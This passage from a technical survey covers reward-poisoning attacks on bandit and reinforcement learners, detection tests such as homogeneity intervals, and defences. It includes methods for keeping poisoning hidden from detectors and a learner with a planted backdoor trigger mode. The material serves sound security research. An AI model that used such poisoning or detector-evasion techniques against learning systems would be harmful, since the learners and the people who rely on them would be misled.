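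An attacker can often make a smaller total change by also raising the rewards of the target policy. In simulations, this greatly reduced the change needed against a victim that plans once from a poisoned description of its environment. It is a bad idea against a victim that learns as it goes, because once the learner follows the target policy, the attacker has to raise its reward at every step. If the attacker lowers only the other rewards, it has to change a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a no-regret learner does in a vanishing share of steps. Simulations with four states confirmed this difference.

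The attacker needs to know the rewards and transitions to calculate ρ, ρ′ and μ′, but not the learner's algorithm. An unsure attacker can lower the other rewards by more than it thinks necessary, because any reduction larger than the formula's also makes the target policy best. This adds little to the total change in rewards if the learner rarely departs from the target policy.

### Using the first victims to study the environment

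Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack called U2 that starts without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the learner's algorithm. It needs a series of L learners that take turns in the same environment for T steps each, like virtual assistants that each learn to serve a similar user. The attacker gathers data from the first few learners and attacks the rest.

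In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, regardless of what the learner did. All policies then have the same expected reward, but a learner that reliably finds good policies has to keep checking, because some action it has hardly tried might have an expected reward slightly above one half. It therefore tries every action in every state, while the attacker records the genuine rewards and transitions. The guaranteed number of visits grows with 1/α², where α is how close to the best policy the learner can reliably get, so a learner that is ten times as accurate gives the attacker about a hundred times as much data.

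After N observations of an action in a state, the attacker can be confident that the true average reward is within u/√N of the observed average. For example, u is about 5.2 in an environment with ten states and two actions, 1,000 learners, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a 5% allowance for error. With 10,000 observations, the attacker can then estimate a reward to within about 0.05. The transitions have a similar bound.

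The attacker then plans for the worst environment that fits these bounds, where the value of straying is as high as plausible and both μ′ and the value of obeying are as low as plausible. The resulting reductions are larger than necessary, but they work in every environment the attacker considers possible.

U2's cost counts the changes to the rewards plus a fixed penalty for every step off the target policy. The guaranteed bound on this cost is higher than the white-box attack's for two reasons. First, the exploring learners add a cost per step proportional to their share of all L learners, which shrinks toward zero as L grows because their number increases only with log L. Second, each reduction in the attack phase may exceed the white-box one by up to m, a tolerance that the attacker chooses. That excess matters only in steps where a learner departs from the target policy.

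These are long-run results, and the rule for ending exploration requires many observations. Suppose rewards in the ten-state environment span a range of 1, each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and m is 0.1. The attacker would then have to see every action in every state at least 1.9 billion times before it could stop exploring. Even with m at 1, an error as large as the whole range of rewards, it would have to see each action in each state at least 19 million times.

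An attacker that has already observed other learners can skip exploration. The amount of reward tampering it needs depends on how often it has seen the rarest combination of state and action, and approaches the amount a white-box attacker needs as these observations accumulate.

### Attacking a single learner

U2 can't attack a lone learner, because it would have to use its only victim for exploration, leaving none to poison. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an attack that learns and poisons at the same time. The learner plays T episodes, each with a fixed number of moves.

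One of their examples has two rooms, A and B, and two moves per episode. Staying in A gives a reward of 0.25, staying in B gives 0.6, and switching rooms gives 1. Without poisoning, the learner always switches, but the attacker wants it always to stay. The table shows how low the reward for switching must be for that to happen, assuming the learner stays put afterwards.

| Room and move | Total from staying | Later reward after switching | Switching must pay less than |
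|---|---|---|---|
| A, first move | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| B, first move | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| A, second move | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, second move | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A white-box attacker can read off the values in the last column. Rangi and colleagues' attacker estimates the rewards but doesn't try to learn where the actions lead. Instead, it assumes that deviating from the target policy leads to the best rewards anywhere and that following it leads to the worst. Even with perfect estimates of the rewards, it would lower the reward for the first switch out of A to below 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, when anything below −0.1 would be enough. The excess grows with the length of an episode. With ten moves, the attacker would lower the reward to below −6.5, when −2.9 would be enough.

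The attacker has to make this change only when the learner strays from the behavior the attacker wants. If the learner's regret grows at the standard rate of √T, so does the total change to the rewards, apart from logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues find that an attacker who doesn't know the environment needs a total change only about √(log T) times as large as a white-box attacker, who does know it. Repeating the attack on L learners requires a total change on the order of L√T, whereas U2 requires one on the order of T log L + L√T, because each learner it uses for exploration spends all T steps on coin flips.

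But the early penalties are extreme. With ten-move episodes, an attacker that knows only that average rewards lie between −1 and 1 starts with a penalty below −19. A learner that knows even roughly what range to expect would have reason to be suspicious.

### When rewards have a floor

Many real reward signals can't go that low. A click is 0 or 1, and a star rating has a minimum. If the attacker has to keep every reward between 0 and 1, the learner still gets at least −0.1 for switching out of A. A learner that switches to B and stays there gets at least 0.6, while one that stays in A gets 0.5. Even knowing every reward and transition doesn't help the attacker, so the limit on the rewards it can set matters more here than what it knows.

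The proof also relies on a rule that the attacker never changes the rewards for target actions, here staying. Rangi and colleagues adopt this rule because the learner collects those rewards in every episode, so the attacker would have to keep changing them. In the two-room example, the rule is stricter than that reason requires. If every episode starts in A, a learner that always stays never enters B. The attacker could make always staying the best policy by lowering the reward for staying in B to 0.4, and would have to change that reward only when the learner strays into B. The reason does hold when many episodes start in B, because the attacker would then have to change the reward in each of them.

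An attacker who can also change the learner's actions needs no knowledge of the environment. Whenever the learner tries to switch rooms, the attacker keeps it where it is and reports a reward of zero. To the learner, switching then seems to give no reward and to leave it in the same room as staying, which gives a reward of 0.25 or 0.6. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works for any environment with positive average rewards and any target policy, with total manipulation of order √T, and that no attack can guarantee success with a lower order of manipulation.

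### Ordinary bandits

In an ordinary bandit, actions don't affect which state comes next, so the attacker has only the arms' average rewards to learn. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts with an attacker who already knows them. Whenever the learner pulls an arm that is better than the target arm, the attacker lowers the reward by the gap between the two averages plus a small margin. This makes the target arm look best. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows with log T, so does the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

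An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could lower the rewards of every arm except the target by a fixed amount. This succeeds only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between another arm's average and the target's. If that gap is 0.31, an attacker who guesses 0.30 fails, and one who guesses 3 changes the reward far more than necessary each time the learner pulls a non-target arm.

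Jun and colleagues' attacker sees each genuine reward before altering it, so it can average the genuine rewards for each arm instead of guessing. When the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's poisoned average below the target's average by a safety margin. The margin covers the attacker's uncertainty and shrinks as the learner pulls the target more often. With two arms and noise of 0.1, the margin is about 0.11 after 100 pulls of the target and 0.014 after 10,000. The attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round and leaves those rewards genuine, so the attacker keeps getting the information it needs.

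Not knowing the arms' average rewards adds only a term for noise to the total change an attacker must make to the rewards. Jun and colleagues tested the attack on ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally a random one. The target arm's average reward was 0.1 lower than the other arm's. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without. The researchers also attacked UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. In 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the target in all but two, compared with 156 times without an attack.

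*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total change to rewards than the one it proposes. It also suggests that UCB may be the easiest popular algorithm to exploit, because it doesn't randomise. One large early reduction in an arm's reward can stop UCB from choosing that arm for a very long time, whereas ε-greedy keeps returning to it by chance.

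Both attacks are designed for particular algorithms. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attack that works on any no-regret bandit learner, even if the attacker doesn't know its algorithm or the average rewards. The attacker does need to know the algorithm if the learner updates in batches, as when a news site retrains overnight on the day's clicks. In that case, the attacker alters the whole batch at once to control the learner's next choice. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to rewards that don't come from fixed distributions.

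Jun and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker can lower a reward, and note that bounded rewards need a separate analysis. A floor of zero should be less of an obstacle here than in the two-room example. Without estimating any averages, an attacker can report zero for every arm except the target from the start, and the target will look best as long as its average reward is positive.

### A problem that only an informed attacker can exploit cheaply

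In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a combination of basic options in each round, such as the roads that make up a route, and sees the outcome of each option it picked. The natural attack is again to report zero for every option outside the target combination, but a rival combination that shares options with the target may keep part of its reward.

Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, compare the target's true reward with the most that any rival would still earn after this zeroing. If the target's reward is higher, the attack works, and the total tampering it needs grows more slowly than the number of rounds and only polynomially with the number of options. If the reward is lower for every acceptable target, some learner resists every attack that stays within those limits on tampering. They require polynomial growth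 because 30 options already form more than a billion combinations, and an attack that had to handle each one separately would be useless.

They then construct a problem in which an attack that needs little tampering exists, but an attacker who doesn't know the average outcomes can't find it efficiently. A small version has ten basic options, a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Every b averages 0.9. One of the a's averages 1 and the others average 0.8. The attacker will accept any pair (aⱼ, bⱼ) as the target. The table shows the learner's choices when a₁ is the one that averages 1.

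| Choice | What the learner observes | True average reward | Reward after zeroing everything outside pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | a₁ and b₁ | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Any other pair | its own a and b | 1.7 | 0 |
| Bundle | all five b's | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Safe option | nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The bundle's reward is the sum of the b's plus a fixed 0.9. An attacker who knows that a₁ is special zeroes everything else, and the learner settles on pair 1. The same attack on any other pair fails, because 1.7 is less than the safe option's 1.8.

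An attacker who doesn't know which a is special has to see them, and the learner reveals aⱼ only when it picks pair j, so the attacker must lead the learner from one pair to the next. The victim is CUCB, the combinatorial version of UCB. CUCB makes an optimistic estimate of each basic option's reward, capped at 1, and picks the combination with the highest total.

For the learner to pick pair 1, its estimates for a₁ and b₁ must add up to at least 1.8, or the safe option would look better. No estimate can exceed 1, so each of these must be at least 0.8. The pair must also look at least as good as the bundle. Since b₁ counts towards both, the estimate for a₁ must be at least the bundle's fixed 0.9 plus the estimates for b₂ to b₅. That leaves at most 0.1 for those four estimates combined, so the attacker has to make b₂ to b₅ look almost worthless.

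To move on to pair 2, the attacker must raise the estimate for b₂ from at most 0.1 to at least 0.8. The learner hasn't picked pair 2 yet, so it can see b₂ only by picking the bundle. The estimate includes an uncertainty bonus of at most 0.1 by this stage, so the average outcome for b₂ must rise from at most 0.1 to at least 0.7. Even if the attacker reports the maximum of 1 every time, this takes at least two new observations for each old one, which at least triples the total.

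Every time the learner picks the bundle, it also observes b₃, b₄ and b₅ again. The attacker has to keep these values low, or the learner won't pick pair 2. To reach pair 3, the attacker must then overturn a record of low observations for b₃ at least three times as long as the one for b₂. Reaching the kth pair takes at least 3^(k−1) rounds with the bundle. With 40 pairs, an attacker would need more than a billion rounds to get through half of them, and would still have an even chance of having missed the special one.

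Balasubramanian and colleagues give a faster growth rate, with at least five new observations for each old one in this example, but their algebra omits a factor of three. With the factor restored, the number of rounds still grows exponentially with the number of pairs, so the conclusion holds.

In an ordinary bandit, the attacker can learn about the arms while attacking them. In this example, however, the false reports that make the learner try one pair also make it less likely to try the next. The attacker could skip the search by picking one pair at random and setting every other reward to zero, but with n pairs this succeeds with probability only 1/n.

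### How common the hard case is

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits are difficult in practice because attackers rarely know the environment. Their other results suggest this conclusion is too broad. In several practical problems, any target the attacker picks earns at least as much as every alternative after the zeroing, so, except when there are ties, the attacker can succeed without knowing any average rewards.

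One such problem is finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network without loops. The learner minimises weight, so the attacker reports the maximum weight of 1 for every link outside its target tree. All spanning trees have the same number of links, so any other tree replaces some of the target's links with links reported at the maximum weight. Other such problems are ranking items by their chance of being clicked and choosing a fixed number of people to reach as many others as possible in one step.

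Routes are different because they can have different numbers of links. If the target route's links cost 2.5 in total, another route with only two links can never appear to cost more than 2, because each link can appear to cost at most 1. As in the two-room example, a limit on rewards protects the learner even from an attacker who knows everything.

They tested these predictions on part of a Flickr social network with 1,892 people and 7,052 links, and on 5,000 films from the MovieLens ratings. For spanning trees, one-step reach and film rankings, the learner picked the target in a steadily growing number of rounds, while the attack's cost grew ever more slowly. In the one-step reach problem, this pattern began after about 5,000 rounds. For routes, the attack worked on average against randomly chosen targets. It failed against routes that the theory classed as unattackable, where the cost kept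 growing in proportion to time and the learner almost never picked the target.

The attack also failed when influence could spread over many steps, a problem that the learner can solve only approximately. In 5,000 rounds, the learner never picked the full target set, and in most rounds it picked at most one of the five target people. The learner may resist the attack, or the test may have been too short. None of these experiments uses the constructed example, so they support the condition for when an attack is possible but don't show how often an attacker's ignorance of the averages affects whether the attack succeeds.

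### Estimating the victim's preferences from its choices

All these attackers could see the genuine rewards. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026), the attacker never sees a reward. Its victim is a contextual bandit, which receives a list of features for each option, such as each film a recommender might suggest, before it chooses. The attacker sees the features and the victim's choices, and can change each feature slightly before the victim receives it.

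Their method, AdvBandit, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. It trains a neural network to score each option so that the victim's recent choices would have been likely under those scores. Each score combines an estimated reward with a bonus for the victim's uncertainty. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so the attacker again recovers only the gaps. Because the victim keeps learning, AdvBandit regularly retrains the network on a sliding window of recent rounds.

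AdvBandit targets the option with the lowest estimated reward and adjusts the features until its model predicts that the victim will choose that option. The estimate may be wrong, because the victim's choices reveal only the sum of the reward and the bonus, so an option the victim has already learned a lot about can look worse than it is. A second learning algorithm sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping it inconspicuous, both by keeping the altered data statistically normal and by avoiding sudden changes between attacks. AdvBandit also chooses when to attack, and in the standard test it had a budget of 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds.

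On restaurant data from Yelp, 78.8% of attacks succeeded against NeuralUCB, a neural version of UCB, 76.6% against a related algorithm, and 66.0% against NeuralTS, which randomises its choices. Attacks succeeded less often against two algorithms designed to withstand corrupted data, with rates of 58.2% for RobustBandit and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB. Against R-NeuralUCB, the share of target choices was between 0.47 and 0.55 across three datasets and a range of budgets, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 for the best earlier attack.

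In the standard test, R-NeuralUCB's total regret reached 673. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theory assumes, the 200 attacked rounds account for at most 200 of this. The rest must come from the other rounds, because of ordinary learning or lasting damage to what the victim had learned.

Telikani and Gandomi also prove a lower bound on the victim's regret when the attacker makes B attacks:

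B × ᾱ − O(√B × √(d/W)) − O(√B × D) − O(√(T log T))

Here ᾱ is the average harm from choosing the target option, adjusted for the size of the feature changes. The next two terms arise because the attacker has to estimate the victim's preferences. The first comes from fitting a model with d parameters to a window of W rounds, and the second from the victim's learning during the D rounds between retrainings. A longer window gives the attacker more data, but the victim's preferences have changed since it made the older choices in that window.

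A separate bound on the attacker's performance includes an error term for victims that the model can't represent exactly. This is the only error term that grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The paper estimates it at about 0.02 per attack, or 4 over 200 attacks, compared with roughly 50 for learning how to balance success and stealth.

The fitting error is a more serious problem for the guarantee. If each option has 100 features, a single layer of the attacker's network with 128 units has 12,800 weights, so √(d/W) is at least 1.6 even if the window covers all 5,000 rounds. The related condition for a profitable attack requires ᾱ to exceed √(d/W) times an unstated constant, but ᾱ can't be more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Unless that constant is small, the theory doesn't explain why AdvBandit succeeds as often as it does in the experiments.

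## A bandit learner that tests its rewards for tampering

The reward attacks on bandits succeed partly because the learner doesn't check its rewards for tampering. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give it a test. If an arm's rewards all come from one fixed distribution, their average should settle as the learner pulls the arm more often. An attacker who lowers the rewards partway through moves the average further than chance would explain.

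The standard attacks set off this check almost at once. Wang and colleagues then ask whether a more careful attacker could steer the learner without setting it off. For two common algorithms, success depends mostly on the random reward from the first arm the learner pulls.

### Intervals that must share a point

After each pull, the learner draws an interval around the arm's average so far. After n pulls, the interval extends a distance β(n) on either side, where

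β(n, δ) = √( (2σ²/n) × log(π²Nn²/(3δ)) )

N is the number of arms, σ measures the noise in the rewards (their standard deviation, if they are normally distributed), and δ is a small probability chosen by the learner. The learner uses what statisticians call a test of homogeneity. It keeps all the intervals and declares an attack if any arm's intervals have no value in common.

The probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the game lasts. If no one has tampered with the rewards, a false alarm can occur only when some interval misses its arm's true mean. An arm's nth interval misses with probability at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the probability of any miss is at most δ/N for each arm and at most δ across all N arms.

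Suppose a learner with two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, pulls the better arm first and gets a reward of 0.9. β(1) is about 0.31, so the first interval runs from 0.59 to 1.21. The upper end of each of that arm's later intervals must be at least 0.59, which limits how low the arm's average can go.

| Pulls of the better arm | β(n) | Lowest average without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
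| 100 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The average can dip early on, but it can't settle below about 0.59.

### When an attack must fail or be seen

Suppose the attacker's target is the other arm, with a mean of 0.4. To make the learner prefer it, the attacker has to bring the better arm's average below 0.4, which would raise the alarm. If the attacker stops at 0.59, the better arm's average is still higher than the target's. If the target's mean were 0.6, the attacker could succeed without raising the alarm by keeping the better arm's average just under 0.6.

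Wang and colleagues prove that this comparison determines the outcome of an attack on UCB1, the version of UCB they study. In this example, UCB1's bonus for uncertainty exceeds β(n) from the eighth round on, so the better arm's average plus its bonus stays above 0.59 as long as there is no alarm. As the learner pulls the target, the target's bonus shrinks until its average plus bonus falls below 0.59. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner pulls a target with a mean of 0.4 at most about 210 times if the attacker changes the rewards by no more than about 13 in total.

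Raising the target's rewards instead would again take too much tampering, because the learner collects those rewards in nearly every round.

If the first reward exceeds the target's mean by less than β(1), an attack can stay hidden and still make the learner pull the target in nearly all rounds, with the share of other pulls shrinking toward zero as the game gets longer. But the attack can take many rounds to work. With a target mean of 0.6, the attacker's margin is only 0.012, and the theorem's upper bound on pulls of the better arm is about 5,400 in a game of 10,000 rounds and about 8,100, or less than 1%, in a game of a million.

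The results for ε-greedy have the same dividing line, but the attack cost rises faster near it. Halving the attacker's slack roughly quadruples the main term in the cost against UCB1 and multiplies it by 16 against ε-greedy.

Neither the attacker nor the learner controls the first reward, so whether a hidden attack is possible depends partly on luck. If the better arm's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chances are as follows.

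| Target's mean | First reward must be below | Chance that a hidden attack is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 87% |

An attacker who wants to succeed whatever the first reward is must risk being detected. In a long enough game, an attack that works at least 95% of the time on a target arm with a mean reward of 0.4 is detected at least about 92% of the time. For a target arm with a mean reward of 0.6, the guaranteed detection rate is only about 40%. The test therefore protects best against the most damaging attacks, which promote a much worse arm.

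This attacker must know the learner's test, and Wang and colleagues assume that δ is public. Like the attacker in Jun and colleagues' work, it doesn't need to know the arms' true means. Keeping δ secret wouldn't help the learner much, because an attacker who thinks δ might be as high as 0.2 can plan for narrower intervals, with β(1) at 0.26, and keep the better arm's average above 0.64 instead of 0.59. Like the radon developer, the attacker allows for its uncertainty by leaving a margin, which here is only 0.05.

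### Learners with built-in triggers

The rewards UCB1 has seen fully determine its choices. Wang and colleagues extend the limit to any algorithm that is guaranteed to have low regret in a long enough game whenever each arm's average reward stays close to its true mean. For this wider class, they can rule out a hidden attack only when the first reward exceeds the target's mean by more than 2β(1). If the first reward is 0.9, the target's mean must be below about 0.28.

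The limit doesn't extend to every algorithm that makes random choices. The paper's counterexample is a learner that normally runs UCB1 but starts in a special mode. It stays in that mode only while the rewards at certain checkpoints exactly match a prescribed list, which also determines which arm it pulls. The checkpoints come at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a coin flip after each one affects the next value on the list. Untampered rewards soon fail to match because they aren't chosen to match the coin flips. The probability that the special mode ends at any given checkpoint t is at most 4/t, so the learner's regret is still low.

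An attacker sees how the coin landed before supplying the next reward, so it can keep the sequence going indefinitely. There are only 14 checkpoints in 10,000 rounds, and the prescribed values are close enough together to pass the test. The attack works with any target and any true mean rewards.

This learner proves that low regret and a homogeneity test together don't guarantee protection, but nobody would deploy it except as a deliberate backdoor. It doesn't show that ordinary randomised algorithms are this weak. The limit holds for ε-greedy, which is also randomised. The paper doesn't prove either protection or weakness for Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses arms by drawing random guesses of their means.

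### The simulations

Wang and colleagues tested games of 10,000 rounds with 10 arms and of 20,000 rounds with 30 arms, repeating each setting 20 times. The noise was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. The attack by Jun and colleagues set off the alarm with high probability. Against UCB1, the alarm usually came just after the learner had pulled every arm once, because the attack had already sharply lowered the other arms' averages. Detection times varied more for ε-greedy, which in these experiments chose arms entirely at random for the first 5,000 or 15,000 rounds.

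The learner never detected the hidden attack. When the first reward exceeded the target's mean by 0.8 × β(1), the learner's pulls of the target grew steadily with the length of the game. The attack failed when the gap was 1.2 × β(1), as the theory predicts.

In the comparison between the two attacks, pulls of the target count only until the alarm goes off. The standard attack's low score therefore depends on the assumption that an alarm ends the attack, although the learner in these simulations has no particular way to end it.

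### A clean first reward

The limit on hidden attacks depends on the attacker leaving an arm's first reward unchanged. If the attacker lowers all of an arm's rewards by the same amount, including the first, the averages and intervals all move down together and overlap as often as before. Wang and colleagues use this to show that their attack on the arms pulled after the first stays hidden. They treat the first arm differently, presumably because the attacker has seen no rewards at that point and can't tell how large a reduction it would need.

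Some attackers won't face this limit on knowledge, because they already know roughly how large the rewards are, perhaps from watching an earlier learner. They could choose a big enough reduction in advance. In the two-armed example, lowering every reward from the better arm by 0.6 would make its mean appear to be 0.3. The arm would then look worse than a target arm with a mean of 0.4, and the learner would no longer be safe from the attack.

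Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove a more general version of this for controllers that learn from stored sensor readings. If an attacker can alter even one sensor's records, some poisoned datasets are identical to untampered data from a different system, so no detector that uses only the dataset is guaranteed to catch the attack. A guarantee requires something more, such as a stretch of data known to be free of attacks. The researchers' controller relies on protected sensors and on fresh measurements that they assume are clean.

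A recent filter for deep reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of assumption. The controller in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) manages a radio network and discards any reward too many standard deviations from the recent average. It computes its first average from a warm-up period before any poisoning begins, then updates it with accepted rewards to follow gradual changes in the network. An attacker might be able to move that average in small steps, which would be harder against a test that keeps every interval since the first pull.

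The more clean data the learner has when an attack begins, the less the attacker can shift its averages without being detected. If the better arm has averaged 0.9 over 100 honest pulls, its average can't settle below about 0.85 without setting off an alarm. After only one honest pull, that limit is 0.59.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can't change genuine rewards and can only add fake ones, such as bad reviews from invented customers. In a test on film ratings, UCB under attack chose the least popular of ten films in 99.68% of a million rounds. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random times, it chose that film in only 0.02% of rounds. The learner has no defences, and Zeng, He and colleagues leave filtering and auditing to future work.

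The homogeneity test would probably have caught this attack. With Zeng and colleagues' settings, the attacker waits until a film has about 350 ratings and then has to lower its average by 0.3 plus a margin for uncertainty. At that point the test allows a drop of about 0.3 at most. They also spread the fake ratings out in small batches to avoid suspicion, but the average ends up falling just as far.

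### Noise and honest change

β(n) is proportional to the noise, so the test is much weaker when rewards are noisy. A click is either 0 or 1, and the usual noise bound for such rewards is σ = 0.5. With two arms and δ at 0.05, β(1) is then 1.56. The first reward can't exceed the target's mean by more than 1, so the result that rules out hidden attacks never applies. The test can still notice a change after many honest clicks, but one first click tells it almost nothing.

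The test also assumes that an arm's true reward distribution never changes. If a restaurant loses its chef, real customers may give it lower ratings, and the learner would declare an attack. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this case because it applies only to a fixed distribution.

*DARLING* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning in changing environments, responds to the same kind of signal by learning again. It runs change detectors on the rewards and transitions and restarts when one fires. It also makes forced checks at regular intervals to detect changes in actions it would otherwise ignore. Restarting is sensible if the environment has really changed, because the old data no longer describe it, but if an attacker caused the change, the learner would be discarding its good data and keeping the tampered data.

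### What to do after an alarm

Wang and colleagues mention restarting the reward estimates as one possible response, but leave the question out of scope. Restarting looks risky in their setting because it discards the honest first reward that limited the attacker, who has by now seen many rewards. The attacker can then shift an arm's rewards by a constant amount from the first new pull, which the test can't detect.

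Restarting works better when the early data are what mislead the learner. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a leader that knows both sides' payoffs and faces a follower that uses UCB. The leader first makes one of the follower's actions pay well, then switches to a strategy under which that action is bad for the follower and good for the leader. The follower keeps choosing the action because it paid well earlier. In a simulated game of 200,000 rounds, built to meet the conditions of their theorem, the leader gained about 55,000 more than it could have by committing to its best fixed strategy. When the follower tested for sudden changes in its rewards, it escaped after three rounds, and the leader ended up about 500 worse off than with the fixed strategy.

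When the homogeneity test raises an alarm, it doesn't show which part of the learner's record to trust. The learner could keep its earlier estimates and ask someone to verify the new rewards, but it would lose reward in the meantime if the arm had really changed.

### What any test could detect

An attack that passes the homogeneity test may still be easy to detect with another test. In the two-armed example, the hidden attack that Wang and colleagues propose would follow a first reward of 0.9 with a second of about −0.23. With normally distributed noise of 0.1, two untampered rewards from the same arm would essentially never differ by that much. The attack passes the homogeneity test because the test's intervals are very wide after one or two pulls. "Stealthy" in their paper means hidden from this test, and a learner that also compared individual rewards would catch the attack on the second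 pull.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines how detectable an attack is in a way that covers every possible test. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the victim observes without an attack and under one. If the divergence is zero, no test does better than guessing. A small divergence limits how well any test can do. For example, if it is 0.01 over everything the victim sees, the paper's inequality implies that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch no more than about 9% of attacks.

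Their attacks are a form of evasion, not poisoning. The attacker changes what a trained victim observes, such as sensor readings, to make it pick bad actions. In their simplest example, the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. A victim that sees the true state earns 1 on average. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees the rarer state twice as often as it should. To stay completely hidden, the attacker must keep the frequencies right, so it can mislead the victim only two thirds of the time, and the victim earns 1/6.

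They also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. An automatic detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught the older attacks nearly every time but rarely caught the limited-divergence attacks. Ten volunteers watching videos also spotted the older attacks, but they judged the limited-divergence attacks unsuspicious about as often as videos without an attack. Ten people are too few to show that humans can't tell the difference.

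Unlike the bandit learner, this victim knows from training what clean observations look like. If the bandit learner knew that the better arm's mean was 0.9, even a constant shift would be easy to detect. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, lowering every reward by 0.3 adds 0.3²/(2 × 0.1²) = 4.5 to the divergence with each pull. If the learner doesn't know the true mean, a shifted arm looks like an untampered arm with a lower mean.

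The same trade-off between stealth and effect appears in other settings. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) computes the least detectable way to alter a controller's actions while keeping its average reward below a chosen level. In *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* (Vurankaya, Milzman and colleagues, 2025), the agent pulling the arms hides its exploration from an observer who expects it to follow a standard algorithm. If its choices must stay close to the expected ones in every round, it can explore arms that look poor to the observer only about √T times in T rounds.

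*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that poison in a training set can work only if it is statistically related to the clean data, and bases a test on that relationship. This supports the general idea that an effective attack leaves a trace, although a learner may not have the clean data it needs to recognise that trace.

### Counting corrupted records

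A learner can also avoid deciding when to raise an alarm. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) attaches a number to each claim that one AI model beats another on a public leaderboard. With high probability, either the claim is true or more than that number of votes were corrupt. The guarantee holds at all times, even against an attacker who watches the published numbers and submits all its fake votes in one burst. It doesn't require the early votes to be free of corruption.

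The number of forged votes a claim can withstand grows with the evidence. If one model wins 60% of the votes, each new vote adds nearly 0.2 to that number, so with 10,000 votes the claim could withstand somewhat fewer than 2,000 forgeries. If the attacker can flip genuine votes after seeing them, the number is about half as large. This method wouldn't help the bandit learner against an attacker who alters every reward from an arm, because there would be more corrupt records than the method could withstand, however much data it had. It suits leaderboards better because a forger there has to compete with many genuine votes.

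On 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, claims about clearly separated models would hold even if about 2,000 votes were forged. Khosravi and Huo compare this with a simulation in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places. Close contests had no such protection. When the method covered all pairs of models at once, it couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was genuine.

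## An agent that assumes its rewards were poisoned

The learner that tested its rewards for tampering relied on a record whose early rewards were untampered. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a victim with no such record. It knows where its actions lead, but the attacker alters the whole reward function before the victim sees any of it. The victim's one advantage is that it expects the attack of Rakhsha and colleagues, which changes the rewards only as much as needed to make the target policy outscore every other policy by a margin ε.

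### Working back from the poisoned rewards

Suppose a learner has two arms with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker wants arm 2 to appear better by a margin of ε = 0.1. The attacker measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. The smallest change that works lowers arm 1 and raises arm 2 by 0.55 each, so the learner sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.55.

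The victim can identify the target, because it is the arm that now looks best. It also knows that the attacker moved the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions, since any other split would have cost more. The true rewards must therefore be

(0.45 + α, 0.55 − α)

for some α of zero or more. These pairs all lie along one line. If α is 0, nobody has tampered with the rewards, and the actual attack corresponds to an α of 0.55.

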